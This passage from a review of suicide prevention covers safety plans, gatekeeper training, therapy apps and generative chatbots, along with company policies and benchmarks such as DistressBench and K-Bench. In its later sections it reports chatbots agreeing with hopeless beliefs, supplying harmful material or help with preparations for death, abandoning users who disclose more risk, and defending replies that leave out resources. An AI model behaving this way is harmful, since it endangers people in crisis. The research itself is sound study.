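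Craig Bryan and his colleagues compared three approaches in a 2017 trial with US soldiers. Some soldiers received a contract for safety, in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide. Others made a crisis response plan, which closely resembles a safety plan and fits on an index card. A third group made the plan and also discussed their reasons for living.

Clinicians had relied for years on no-suicide contracts, in which patients promise not to kill themselves. Stanley and Brown found no evidence that these contracts work, and warned that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing their clinician. *One Size Does Not Fit All* distinguishes the contracts from safety plans, which set out what patients will do when a crisis comes.

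*The Airman's Edge Project* reports 76% fewer suicide attempts with the plans than with the usual approach, and a faster fall in suicidal thoughts and distress. *The Zero Suicide Model* reports that they also reduced hospital stays. Bryan's team tested the plans on their own, so this is also the best sign that a plan can help without a programme of calls.

But the 76% figure compares planning with promising, so it does not measure what the conversation about reasons for living added. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* reports that more frequent use and better recall of the enhanced plan were associated with a fall in suicidal thoughts, but soldiers who were already recovering may have found the plan easier to use and remember. The trial is good evidence for making a plan, but not good evidence that discussing reasons for living prevents further attempts.

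Asking about protective factors can still help a crisis worker learn whom to involve and what to protect, and the answer may make a painful conversation more bearable. These are sounder reasons to ask than expecting the question itself to save a life.

### Belonging, burden and "think of your family"

Helpers who use the interpersonal theory of suicide listen for two beliefs, thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness. In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues describe the first as loneliness combined with the feeling that nobody returns one's care, and the second as self-hatred combined with the belief that one is a liability to other people. The theory's third element is acquired capability, the loss of some of the fear of death and pain that normally holds people back. A conversation can do little about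 that, so helpers concentrate on the first two.

Loneliness and feeling like a burden call for different help. A lonely person may feel better after an evening in company, which the third step of the safety plan tries to arrange. Company may not help someone who feels like a burden, and it can make things worse if they notice how much trouble everyone is taking. A helper might ask that person what makes them feel like a burden, or who has relied on them lately.

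Telling a suicidal person to "think of your family" can backfire. Someone who feels like a burden has probably thought about their family a lot and concluded that the family would be better off without them. The advice doesn't address that belief, and it adds guilt. The moderators of r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum with more than half a million members, forbid guilt-tripping and "tough love" in replies.

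Family also keeps many people alive. Selflessness was one of Singer's four themes, and the father in Stanley and Brown's example went to hospital because of his children. But talking about family hurts some people, and a helper can't tell whether it will help or hurt without asking. Even a loving family may be the wrong place to send someone right away. For adolescents, Stanley and Brown advise against listing relatives they often fight with.

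The warning about family is an inference from the theory and from experience, and the theory itself may not fit everyone. Shimgekar and colleagues applied it to 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, but sorting posts by a theory's categories does not test whether the theory is right. They also describe two rival theories. The three-step theory puts more weight on psychological pain and hopelessness, and the integrated motivational-volitional model puts more on feeling defeated and trapped. A man trapped by debt may know that his family loves him and still want to die. He may need help with the debt more than reassurance that they love him. Belonging also explained little of the benefit in the jail study, which is another reason not to treat connection as the whole answer.

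### Telling people their reasons or drawing them out

Suppose a woman says nothing keeps her going. One helper tells her she has a good job, two children and her whole life ahead of her. Another asks what got her through last weekend, when she felt the same way.

The first helper may be right on every point and still fail to persuade the woman, because a person in despair can find an objection to each one. If she tells the second helper "the dog needed feeding", she is unlikely to dispute her own answer. The helper also learns something specific to use tonight, such as who else knows the dog and when it next needs a walk.

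Stanley and Brown take this view of the whole safety plan. They think a list of coping strategies written by the clinician is unlikely to help unless the clinician knows what the patient finds compelling. But if the patient can't think of anything, they want the clinician to offer suggestions and let the patient choose.

Whether to ask suicidal people for their own ideas or offer them options is mostly a matter of clinical judgement, and trials have not settled it. In one trial that Homan and colleagues reviewed, some patients wrote their own plans for handling suicidal moments and others chose from ready-made options on a help sheet. The review classes both as effective. Motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which people voice their own reasons for change, is the most developed method of eliciting people's own ideas. One trial that added it to safety planning had just 36 adolescents,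 too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Asking first and offering options when the person is stuck seems sensible, and the trials provide no evidence against it.

### Helpers who are not clinicians

Gatekeepers do some of this work without clinical training. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which some people compare to CPR. The gatekeeper asks directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. The gatekeeper then gently persuades them to get help, which can be as simple as asking, "Can I find you help?", and connects them to the right service.

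The method combines engagement and referral in one conversation. A teacher who hands over a phone number without asking anything skips two of the three steps, as does one who listens for an hour but never mentions other help. But gatekeepers do less than a clinician using a safety plan, because they mainly strengthen one protective factor, the connection to care, and leave coping skills and reasons for living to whoever helps the person next.

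It is much easier to show that gatekeepers have learned the method than to show that it prevents suicide. After a course, trainees may know the questions and feel more confident asking them, but that doesn't show that the people around them are safer. Suicide attempts are rare enough in a school or workplace that a study would need to follow a great many people to detect a difference. The case for gatekeeping therefore rests largely on its being sensible and inexpensive.

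Some programmes give non-clinicians a larger role. The Airman's Edge Project trains peer mentors in the US military to write crisis response plans with colleagues in distress. The 76% reduction in attempts may not hold when peer mentors help write the plans, because researchers first developed and tested the plan for use in mental health settings. The clinicians in the jail study had master's degrees, training and supervision, and experts scored a sample of their sessions for quality. A peer mentor can follow the same headings on an index card, but may not notice that the person in distress is afraid of someone they have listed.

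## What software has achieved without a human helper

A phone can store the headings of a safety plan and show them when no clinician or peer mentor is awake, but the plan may not work as well if nobody helps the user write it. Most of the evidence on software used without a human helper comes from fixed programs, which give every user the same prepared lessons. Researchers have only recently begun to study generative chatbots, which compose a new reply each time, with people who are suicidal.

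### Safety plans and therapy lessons on a phone

Trials of safety-plan apps tend to compare an app with a paper plan. *MYPLAN* describes a Danish trial designed to give 546 patients of suicide prevention clinics one or the other. *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* describes an Irish pilot that makes the same comparison with 80 people aged 16 to 35. Both groups in each trial also receive ordinary mental health care. These trials can show whether people do better with a plan on their phone, but not whether software can replace the person who helps them write it.

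Self-guided therapy programs come closer to running without a human helper. Most teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy to Reduce Suicidal Ideation* (Büscher, Torok and colleagues, 2020) pooled six randomised trials with 1,567 people. Programs aimed directly at suicidal thoughts reduced them more than the control conditions did, and there were early signs that the benefit lasted.

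However, programs described as "self-guided" may still involve some human help. A later review, *The Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Suicidal Ideation or Behaviors*, included programs with some human support, such as written feedback. It also included trials whose control group was on a waiting list or received nothing, which makes almost any program look better. In *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation*, Torok, Han and colleagues (2022) used a stricter comparison, giving 455 young Australians with recent suicidal thoughts either a therapy app called LifeBuoy or a control app that took up about as much of their attention. Suicidal thoughts eased more in the LifeBuoy group, though the main outcome was the severity of those thoughts rather than suicidal behavior.

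The one trial here with suicide attempts as its main outcome had disappointing results. In *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* (2025), Bryan, Simon and colleagues recruited 339 patients from six US psychiatric units. Half the patients received OTX-202, an app with twelve CBT lessons of 10 to 15 minutes, delivered through a chatbot, narrated videos and actors playing former patients. The other half received a similar-looking app with safety planning and general information but no training in managing emotions. Both groups also received the usual hospital care.

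The researchers were able to follow up 266 people. Twenty of those with OTX-202 attempted suicide, compared with 11 of those with the control app. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial's safety board stopped enrolment early because the app had so little prospect of showing a benefit. When the researchers also counted attempts that people broke off or others interrupted, and counted repeat attempts separately, OTX-202 had the lower total, with 34 compared with 49 for the control app, though chance could explain that difference too. Only one person in eight finished all twelve lessons.

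Both apps included safety planning, so the trial tested the extra lessons and provides little evidence about the plan itself. Some of the authors work for Oui Therapeutics, the company behind OTX-202, and they published a result that went against the company's interests. The news service HealthDay covered the trial under the title *Phone app reduces suicide among high risk patients*, which the main outcome does not support.

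In a smaller study of the same app, *OTX-202 Smartphone App to Reduce Suicidal Ideation Among High-Risk Transition-Age Youth*, 59 young outpatients used it for twelve weeks. Their suicidal thoughts fell sharply, and by the end more than half of them reported none. Without a control group, the study cannot show how much of this improvement was due to the app, because the patients were also receiving treatment and some would have recovered anyway.

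### An eight-minute exercise on Tumblr

Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, tried to reach people in distress online who were unlikely to enrol in a hospital trial. When someone searched the social network for one of more than 1,300 terms related to mental health, Tumblr displayed links to crisis lines and other resources. An automated account run by Koko, a nonprofit where one of the three authors worked, also sent the user a direct message. Users who told the account they were struggling with self-harm received a list of crisis lines from around the world and a link to an exercise called Project SAVE.

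The exercise takes about eight minutes. It explains how changing what people do can change how they feel, presents accounts from other teenagers who have hated or hurt themselves, and suggests other ways to cope. At the end, the program draws users out by having them write advice for someone in the same position, so that they are the ones giving help.

People started Project SAVE 2,961 times and finished it 1,652 times (56%). Among teenagers who finished, the average self-hatred score fell from 5.7 to 5.1 out of 7, and the wish to stop harming themselves rose from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5. Two other short exercises, open to people with a wider range of problems, reduced hopelessness by about half a point on a four-point scale. People finished one 57% of the time and the other, which Tumblr had advertised widely, 25% of the time.

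These changes are small and were measured minutes apart, only in people who reached the last page. Those who found the exercise useless or upsetting were presumably more likely to leave early, and their answers were not recorded. There was no control group. An earlier randomised trial of a 30-minute version, with 565 young people, found less self-hatred immediately afterwards than after a comparison exercise. But *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* found no significant benefit from that version on its chosen outcomes, and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

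Dobias and colleagues also found that drop-out rose sharply on pages with writing prompts. Using a chatbot involves constant writing, though people who chose to open a chat may mind this less than people who clicked on an exercise.

### Trials of generative chatbots

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, had its first randomised trial in 2025. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* covers 210 adults, recruited through Meta advertisements, who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot straight away and the others went on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more among Therabot's users.

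The trial was not designed to test whether Therabot helps people in a suicidal crisis. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites it among trials that tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. Therabot also did not work entirely alone. When it detected suicidal content, it offered a button for emergency services or a crisis line, and the research team was ready to intervene. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI is ready to operate "fully autonomously in mental health".

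A waiting list is also a weak comparison for a chatbot, since most people could open ChatGPT instead. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) therefore assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. This design is better, but the outcomes were again depression, anxiety and well-being.

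One study did include many people with suicidal thoughts, though it was designed to test an alarm system. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) recruited two groups of adults to use Sona, a wellness chatbot. On a questionnaire, 13% of the first group said they had recently thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, as did 20.5% of the second group, which included only people with at least mild depression or anxiety. Each such answer alerted a clinician, who began trying to contact the person within about 11 minutes on average. Clinicians reached 31% of those who triggered an alert in the first group and 42% in the second.

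The paper's listed affiliations include a digital therapeutics company and a university psychiatry department, and the study had no control group. It did not test whether talking to Sona, or to the clinicians, made anyone safer. It does show that many people with suicidal thoughts will use a chatbot for general well-being, and that a human backup may fail to reach most of them.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which a generative chatbot helps suicidal people write a safety plan. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research in June 2026 and concluded that the effects of chatbots' replies on clinical outcomes still needed study.

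### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

In the absence of trials, people often cite users' own reports. The best-known example is a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app, published in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). In late 2021, the students answered open questions about their lives and their use of the app. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One thought it was almost certainly the only reason they had survived at least one crisis.

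There is no good reason to dismiss these accounts. The students had nothing obvious to gain from them, since everyone who completed the survey received the same $20 gift card. Nobody had asked about suicide directly, so other students may have had similar experiences without mentioning them. The accounts also suggest that a chatbot might help because many users valued having someone to talk to at any hour who would not judge them.

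The 3% does not measure how often Replika helped, because the researchers did not know how many of the 1,006 had been close to an attempt. They emailed people on the app's user list and accepted only those who had used it for more than a month. Students who had tried Replika in a crisis, found it useless and deleted it were unlikely to qualify, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. Like callers to crisis lines, the thirty had to guess what they would have done without help.

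Maples and colleagues write in their abstract that Replika halted suicidal ideation, but in the main text they write that it stopped people from attempting suicide. A person can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts for months. In 2021, Replika included some lines written by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis services when they typed certain words about suicide or depression. Any good it did may have come partly from those referrals.

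One student reported feeling dependent on Replika for their mental health, and two disliked its sexual conversations. About 37% of the students described no benefit.

Testimonials on forums are even harder to interpret, because people choose both whether to post and where. Varadarajan and colleagues collected posts from 33 Reddit communities, including one for people in relationships with AI companions and another for people who oppose AI. Readers of these two communities would form very different ideas of what chatbots do. The researchers used the posts to decide what to ask in a survey, and say their results cannot show how common an experience is. That is a sensible use for testimonials, whether grateful or angry, because a single credible account can show that something is possible and worth studying.

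One survey covered 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and they reported about as much benefit as the others but more harm. Two-thirds of those with recent active suicidal thoughts said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced a belief with no basis. The figure was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts.

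In the survey, 107 people said that staying safe from urges to harm or kill themselves was a very important reason to use AI, and 65 of them said it helped with this often or almost every time. The survey cannot show whether chatbots did help keep them safe. It also cannot show whether chatbots respond worse to people in more distress, since those people may have different conversations or remember them differently.

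### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Reading conversations avoids some of the problems of relying on memory. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth has had research funding from it. All the users had agreed to share their data for research and may differ from those who refused.

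Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can give crisis contacts in its replies, and separate software scans the user's messages and displays a banner when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The researchers ran every conversation through a language model four times. Psychologists read the conversations that the model flagged but the scanner had missed, and confirmed that 80 of them involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had given crisis contacts in 77 of the 80. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

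Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the language model flagged. But the psychologists had found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of the 800. Without those 264, the rate is between 0.6% and 4%, depending on how many of the scanner's own 456 detections were genuine. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations for the study. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash gave crisis contacts in all six. That is encouraging, but six successes in six cases are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

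The audit measured whether users received crisis contacts, not whether they were better off. One of the three users in the failed cases left feedback saying that the conversation had made the urge to self-harm go away. Ash had given that person crisis contacts a week earlier. The audit counted this conversation as a failure, but would have passed one that displayed the number and left the user in despair. The paper acknowledges that it studied safety behaviour and not clinical benefit. Its results suggest that a specialised chatbot can provide a referral fairly reliably, but they don't show whether the rest of the conversation helps.

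### From better mood to fewer attempts

Better mood, fewer suicidal thoughts and fewer suicide attempts do not always go together. In the research on safety plans, people made fewer attempts without any clear change in their suicidal thoughts. A chatbot could instead make people feel better for an evening without changing what they do in the next crisis.

The Therabot trial found a benefit for mood. Glasner and colleagues recorded suicidal thoughts but did not test whether Sona reduced them. No study appears to have compared suicide attempts between people who used a generative chatbot and similar people who did not. The closest is the OTX-202 trial, which tested prepared lessons rather than a generative chatbot and found no benefit.

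A trial measuring suicide attempts would have to be large because most people, even in high-risk groups, do not attempt suicide in a given year. Bryan and colleagues could plan for as few as 391 participants only because they hoped to cut the rate of attempts by 62%. Homan and colleagues' review of brief help after an attempt found a reduction of about a quarter, which is a more realistic hope for a chatbot.

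A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of people who attempt suicide without the chatbot, and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 comes from the common standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. Suppose 10% of recently discharged patients would attempt suicide within a year and the chatbot reduced this to 7.5%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.069) ÷ 0.000625, or about 2,000 people in each group. The table shows how quickly the total grows as the outcome becomes rarer. The starting rates are illustrative, and the last column assumes that researchers lose touch with one person in five.

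| Outcome over a year | Rate without and with the chatbot | People needed in total | People to enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, recently discharged patients | 10% and 7.5% | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Attempts, a broader group with suicidal thoughts | 2% and 1.5% | 22,000 | 27,000 |
| Deaths by suicide, a high-risk group | 0.1% and 0.075% | 440,000 | 550,000 |

The Therabot trial had 210 participants. Even if it had enrolled suicidal people and counted their suicide attempts, it could have detected only a very large effect.

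A company with as many users as OpenAI would have less trouble finding enough participants than obtaining their consent, learning what happened to them afterwards and deciding what the comparison group should receive. One ethical option would be to give everyone crisis contacts and emergency advice, and vary only whether the chatbot also works on a safety plan.

Health systems have already run a trial on this scale, reported in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*. Researchers used medical records to find outpatients at raised risk and randomly assigned them to usual care or an offer of extra help. One kind of help was online training in coping skills, with messages from a coach. The researchers then looked for suicide attempts in medical, insurance and death records, so they did not have to rely on patients answering the phone. The results, published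 in 2022, showed that patients offered the online training had harmed themselves more often than those in usual care. The training had seemed safe to offer, and only a trial that large could have revealed the harm.

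## How current chatbots respond to suicidal users

Without a trial of that kind to guide them, AI companies have chosen different ways for their chatbots to respond to suicidal users. In early 2026, ChatGPT might offer a distressed user a calming exercise, while Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis contacts and end the discussion.

### How a reply is put together

Users usually see output from more than one system. When someone writes "I don't think anyone would miss me", a language model composes the reply, and its wording depends largely on the model's training. Developers train a model on examples of good replies and then have people try to provoke bad ones.

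An app may also have a separate scanner, called a classifier, as Ash does. The classifier can trigger a crisis banner or block the model's reply. The banner doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it can be missing from a thoughtful reply or appear above a poor one.

A badly aimed filter can leave distressed users without a reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for the company Scale AI and found that one, as its provider served it, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34% of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

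Other companies build products on these models through an API, a connection that lets software send messages to a model without going through the developer's app. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, compared the developers' apps with the API. It found that, apart from their crisis banners, the apps were generally no safer. A reply's safety therefore seems to depend mostly on the model's training. A companion app built on the same model would have no crisis banner unless its makers added one.

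OpenAI publishes much of the policy behind its chatbots' responses as the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm to users and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and it acknowledges that its goals can conflict. These two may well conflict over suicide, because a short referral is easier to defend in public than a long conversation that went wrong, even if long conversations would help more people overall. The *Model Spec* also acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully follow it, so the policy is weak evidence of what a user will see.

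### What the companies say they do

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public documents in February 2026. The table gives the main differences they found.

| Company | Stated approach | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Acknowledge the person's feelings, offer grounding exercises and direct them to professional care | Crisis contacts, protections for teenagers |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Reduce the model's tendency to agree with hopeless thoughts | A classifier that triggers a crisis banner, adults only |
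| Google (Gemini) | Show crisis contacts and stop when a message looks very likely to involve suicide or self-harm | Filters for dangerous content, parental controls |
| Meta (Llama) | Give developers a safety model that labels suicide and self-harm content | Blocking and banners, if the developer turns them on |
| xAI (Grok) | Forbid content that promotes or facilitates harm to human life, including the user's own | Crisis contacts, reportedly shown inconsistently |
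| DeepSeek | No mention of suicide or self-harm in its terms of use | No published safety framework |

OpenAI's approach, which included grounding exercises, was the closest to active engagement. These exercises turn a person's attention from distressing thoughts to their surroundings. In the best-known version, the user names five things they can see, four they can touch, and so on down to one. This coping skill may help someone through a short period of distress, but it is a small part of what a crisis worker would do. In Saltz and Leibowicz's summary, no company has its chatbot draw up a safety plan or ask about reasons for living.

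OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the number of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%. These percentages do not show how many poor replies remained. For users under 18, OpenAI tells the model to take extra care with suicide and self-harm, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of those rules.

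Anthropic has focused on the risk that an agreeable model will agree with a user that things are hopeless, and it runs automated tests for this. In a statement for Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, it also mentioned classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and training informed by experts.

Google's policy came closest to only referring users to humans. A Google director told Axios that the company was using the approach it had relied on for years to help people find good information and crisis support in its AI tools too. That approach comes from search, where people expect a list of links, but someone who has been talking to Gemini for an hour may expect an answer.

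Meta's position is different because other companies can build products on Llama. Meta forbids them to use it for suicide or self-harm and supplies a tool for detecting such content, but each developer decides whether to use the tool. A user may not know that an app uses Llama or which safeguards its developer turned on.

These documents go out of date quickly. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published after a workshop in March 2026, identified six common types of response and found that most prominent companies used several of them. The companies were still struggling to hand over users who prefer talking to an AI to a person, and to decide how far guidance written for human helpers applies to software. In February, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly to a person, though OpenAI has since introduced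 Trusted Contact, which involves someone the user has chosen.

### Help and harm in the same reply

Early tests of chatbots used single questions. In a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain, 13 clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and the researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini those questions (PsyPost). The chatbots generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones (Fortune, 2025). Developers have since replaced those models, and answers to single questions show little about how a chatbot handles a conversation.

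Transluce's evaluation is far larger and more recent. It tested 77 model variants from eight developers, including all six in the table, and the variants dated from May 2024 to July 2026. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and simulated more than 50,000 conversations between them and the chatbots. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

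The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people much more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often, in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining problems tend to arise when a model treats the person's situation as a task to complete. Models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and occasionally helped with practical preparations for death. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, with the model urging the user to seek support and then supplying the harmful material.

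Chatbots now more often offer help in the same reply that supplies the material a suicidal user asked for, partly because they offer help in replies where they once offered none. This is an improvement over older models, which were more likely to supply the material without expressing concern. But the crisis line in such a reply may do little good, because the user has what they asked for and can easily skip the paragraph above it.

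Transluce's percentages do not show how often this happens to real users. It designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, which should raise the failure rate. It could also only test the older models through the API, although most people had used them in apps with other safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic, but simulations cannot show whether a real person would feel better or worse afterwards. Transluce also depended on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for special access to their systems. It published a template of its agreements with them, along with the transcripts, so that others could check its work.

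### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The article appears to be based on DistressBench, which came out the same month, and whose results are less alarming than the headline.

For DistressBench, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. A language model drafted a checklist for each conversation from their notes, and the clinicians and counsellors revised it and gave each item a weight. A panel of three language models judged which items each chatbot's reply satisfied. The median chatbot scored 71% of the available weight and the best scored 88%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41%, largely because it often failed to recognize that the user was in crisis.

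After fully recognising the crisis, models missed at least one recommended step involving resources, such as naming the service that best suited the user, 35% of the time. This is the figure closest to TIME's description. In the 200 of these conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, the model had usually made a referral, but an incomplete or generic one. It had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%.

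Models did worse on de-escalation, which means helping to make the crisis less intense. The median model met 46% of the weighted criteria for it, compared with 94.5% for avoiding harmful content and 98% for avoiding moralising. The best model reached 75% on de-escalation, so the others could probably do better with current technology. Models did only slightly better as the danger grew, averaging 70% when the user was planning self-harm and 72% when the user was acting on it.

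Rein and colleagues also showed models their own reply and a better-scoring one, without saying which was which, and asked which they would send. The models usually chose their own, even when they could identify the better-scoring reply when given the criterion. When asked to justify their choice, they often argued that it was right to leave out the extra resources. Training may have given models a different standard for crisis replies than the clinicians used, and the study cannot establish which standard serves users better.

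The checklist may also favour long replies, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item. The top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, against 320 across all models, and it fell from first place to seventh after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may overcorrect, since naming a crisis line or working on a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may still not read a 747-word reply, especially on a phone.

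### A model that withdrew

Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that an openly available model withdrew from the conversation as users disclosed more signs of risk. They warn that this could discourage people from seeking further help or leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned.

A man who tells a chatbot about his divorce might get a sympathetic question in reply. When he mentions that he has been drinking, the chatbot might advise him to see a doctor, and when he writes that he wishes he were dead, it might give him a phone number without asking him anything. Each reply is defensible alone, but he may well conclude that he shouldn't have mentioned the drinking or the wish to die.

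The study tested one model and presented the risk factors in only a few orders. If the most serious disclosure usually comes late, it is hard to tell whether the model is reacting to the accumulated risk, the latest disclosure or the length of the conversation. The warning that users may feel abandoned is a plausible inference, because the study did not follow suicidal people to see what they did next.

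The newer models in DistressBench showed little sign of this pattern. They scored about the same when the user's intent to self-harm was ambiguous (71.6%) as when it was explicit (70.7%), which would be surprising if they gave a blanket refusal in the explicit cases. But these scores come from different conversations, so they don't show how a model responds as one person discloses more over time. Withdrawal is probably a fault of some models but not all, and developers would need to test for it separately.

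### What the tests reward

Developers tend to improve what they measure, so it matters whether a model could pass these tests by giving a crisis number and saying little else.

VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, simulates users at various levels of suicide risk and has a language model grade the chatbot's replies against clinicians' criteria. It is designed to measure safety, not benefit, so a perfect score would not show that the chatbot helped anyone. In September 2026, Spring Health (2026) asked for public comment on an extension covering users at risk of harm from other people.

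FirstAidBench bases its standards on two training courses for gatekeepers and other non-clinicians. Its *Technical Report* describes a "safety floor" of four pillars, including detecting distress and handing the person over safely. The benchmark tests whether a model detects risk in the middle of an ordinary task, which many tests leave out. But it doesn't specify how interactive the model should be between detecting the risk and handing the person over, which is where referral-only and active engagement differ.

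SIM-VAIL (*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tests chatbots for harmful replies, using simulated users who have particular psychiatric vulnerabilities and press the chatbot in ways that might draw out such replies. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) point out that each test conversation runs for at most ten turns and stops when the chatbot fails, so it cannot show whether the chatbot would have noticed its mistake and recovered.

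Vowels and colleagues built K-Bench partly to fill such gaps. It has 200 simulated users, some with several risks at once and some with none, and conversations of up to 20 turns. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 on a combined measure of how well they judged and explored risk. Nearly all of the 125 model set-ups judged risk well, averaging 99.8, but they averaged only 80 on exploring it, which means finding out what is going on with the user, and the weakest scored 22.

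The table gives a rough estimate, based on the design of each test, of how a referral-only model would do.

| Test | What it mainly rewards | Likely result for a referral-only model |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Safe handling of suicide risk | Good on avoiding harm and directing users to people, weaker wherever the criteria call for questions about the risk |
| FirstAidBench | Noticing distress and handing over safely | Good, provided it notices the distress |
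| SIM-VAIL | Avoiding harmful replies under pressure | Good, unless the judges treat a sudden cut-off as harmful |
| DistressBench | Completing the steps clinicians chose for each user | Poor on de-escalation and compassion, fair on resources |
| K-Bench | Asking about risk and holding a supportive conversation | Poor on exploring risk |

A company could therefore choose a test that suits its policy. The same replies from a referral-only chatbot might score very well on FirstAidBench and only moderately on K-Bench. None of the five tests measures whether the user called anyone, felt less alone or was safer the next day. A model that engages with users and scores well on K-Bench can do what clinicians recommend, which is a reason to test it in a proper trial.

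The best models come close to full marks on K-Bench, while the median model on DistressBench misses more than a quarter of what clinicians asked for. The tests cover different models and use different marking schemes, so neither measures crisis support in general. K-Bench also used GPT-4o to play the users and to judge the replies. Vowels and colleagues checked that the simulated users resembled real ones, but only against people who were not at risk.

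OpenAI has published its own test, MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), OpenAI argues that most evaluations focus on emergencies and neglect everyday mental health conversations. Covering everyday conversations makes sense because many people who later reach a crisis start with an ordinary problem. But because OpenAI wrote the test, it also helped decide what counts as a good answer.

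### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. After two hours of talk about hopelessness, most of the text the model is continuing is hopeless, and the developer's instructions are a small part of it. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. An assistant that gently questioned "nobody would miss me" early in a conversation may therefore treat it as a fact two hours later.

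Classifiers that check each message separately can also miss warning signs that build up gradually. Memory features could help the assistant notice a user's decline over several weeks, but they can also carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. Vowels and colleagues describe other problems that can develop during a conversation. A model may fail to return to an ambiguous remark, repeat the same reassurance while the danger rises, or continue with advice that no longer fits the person's situation.

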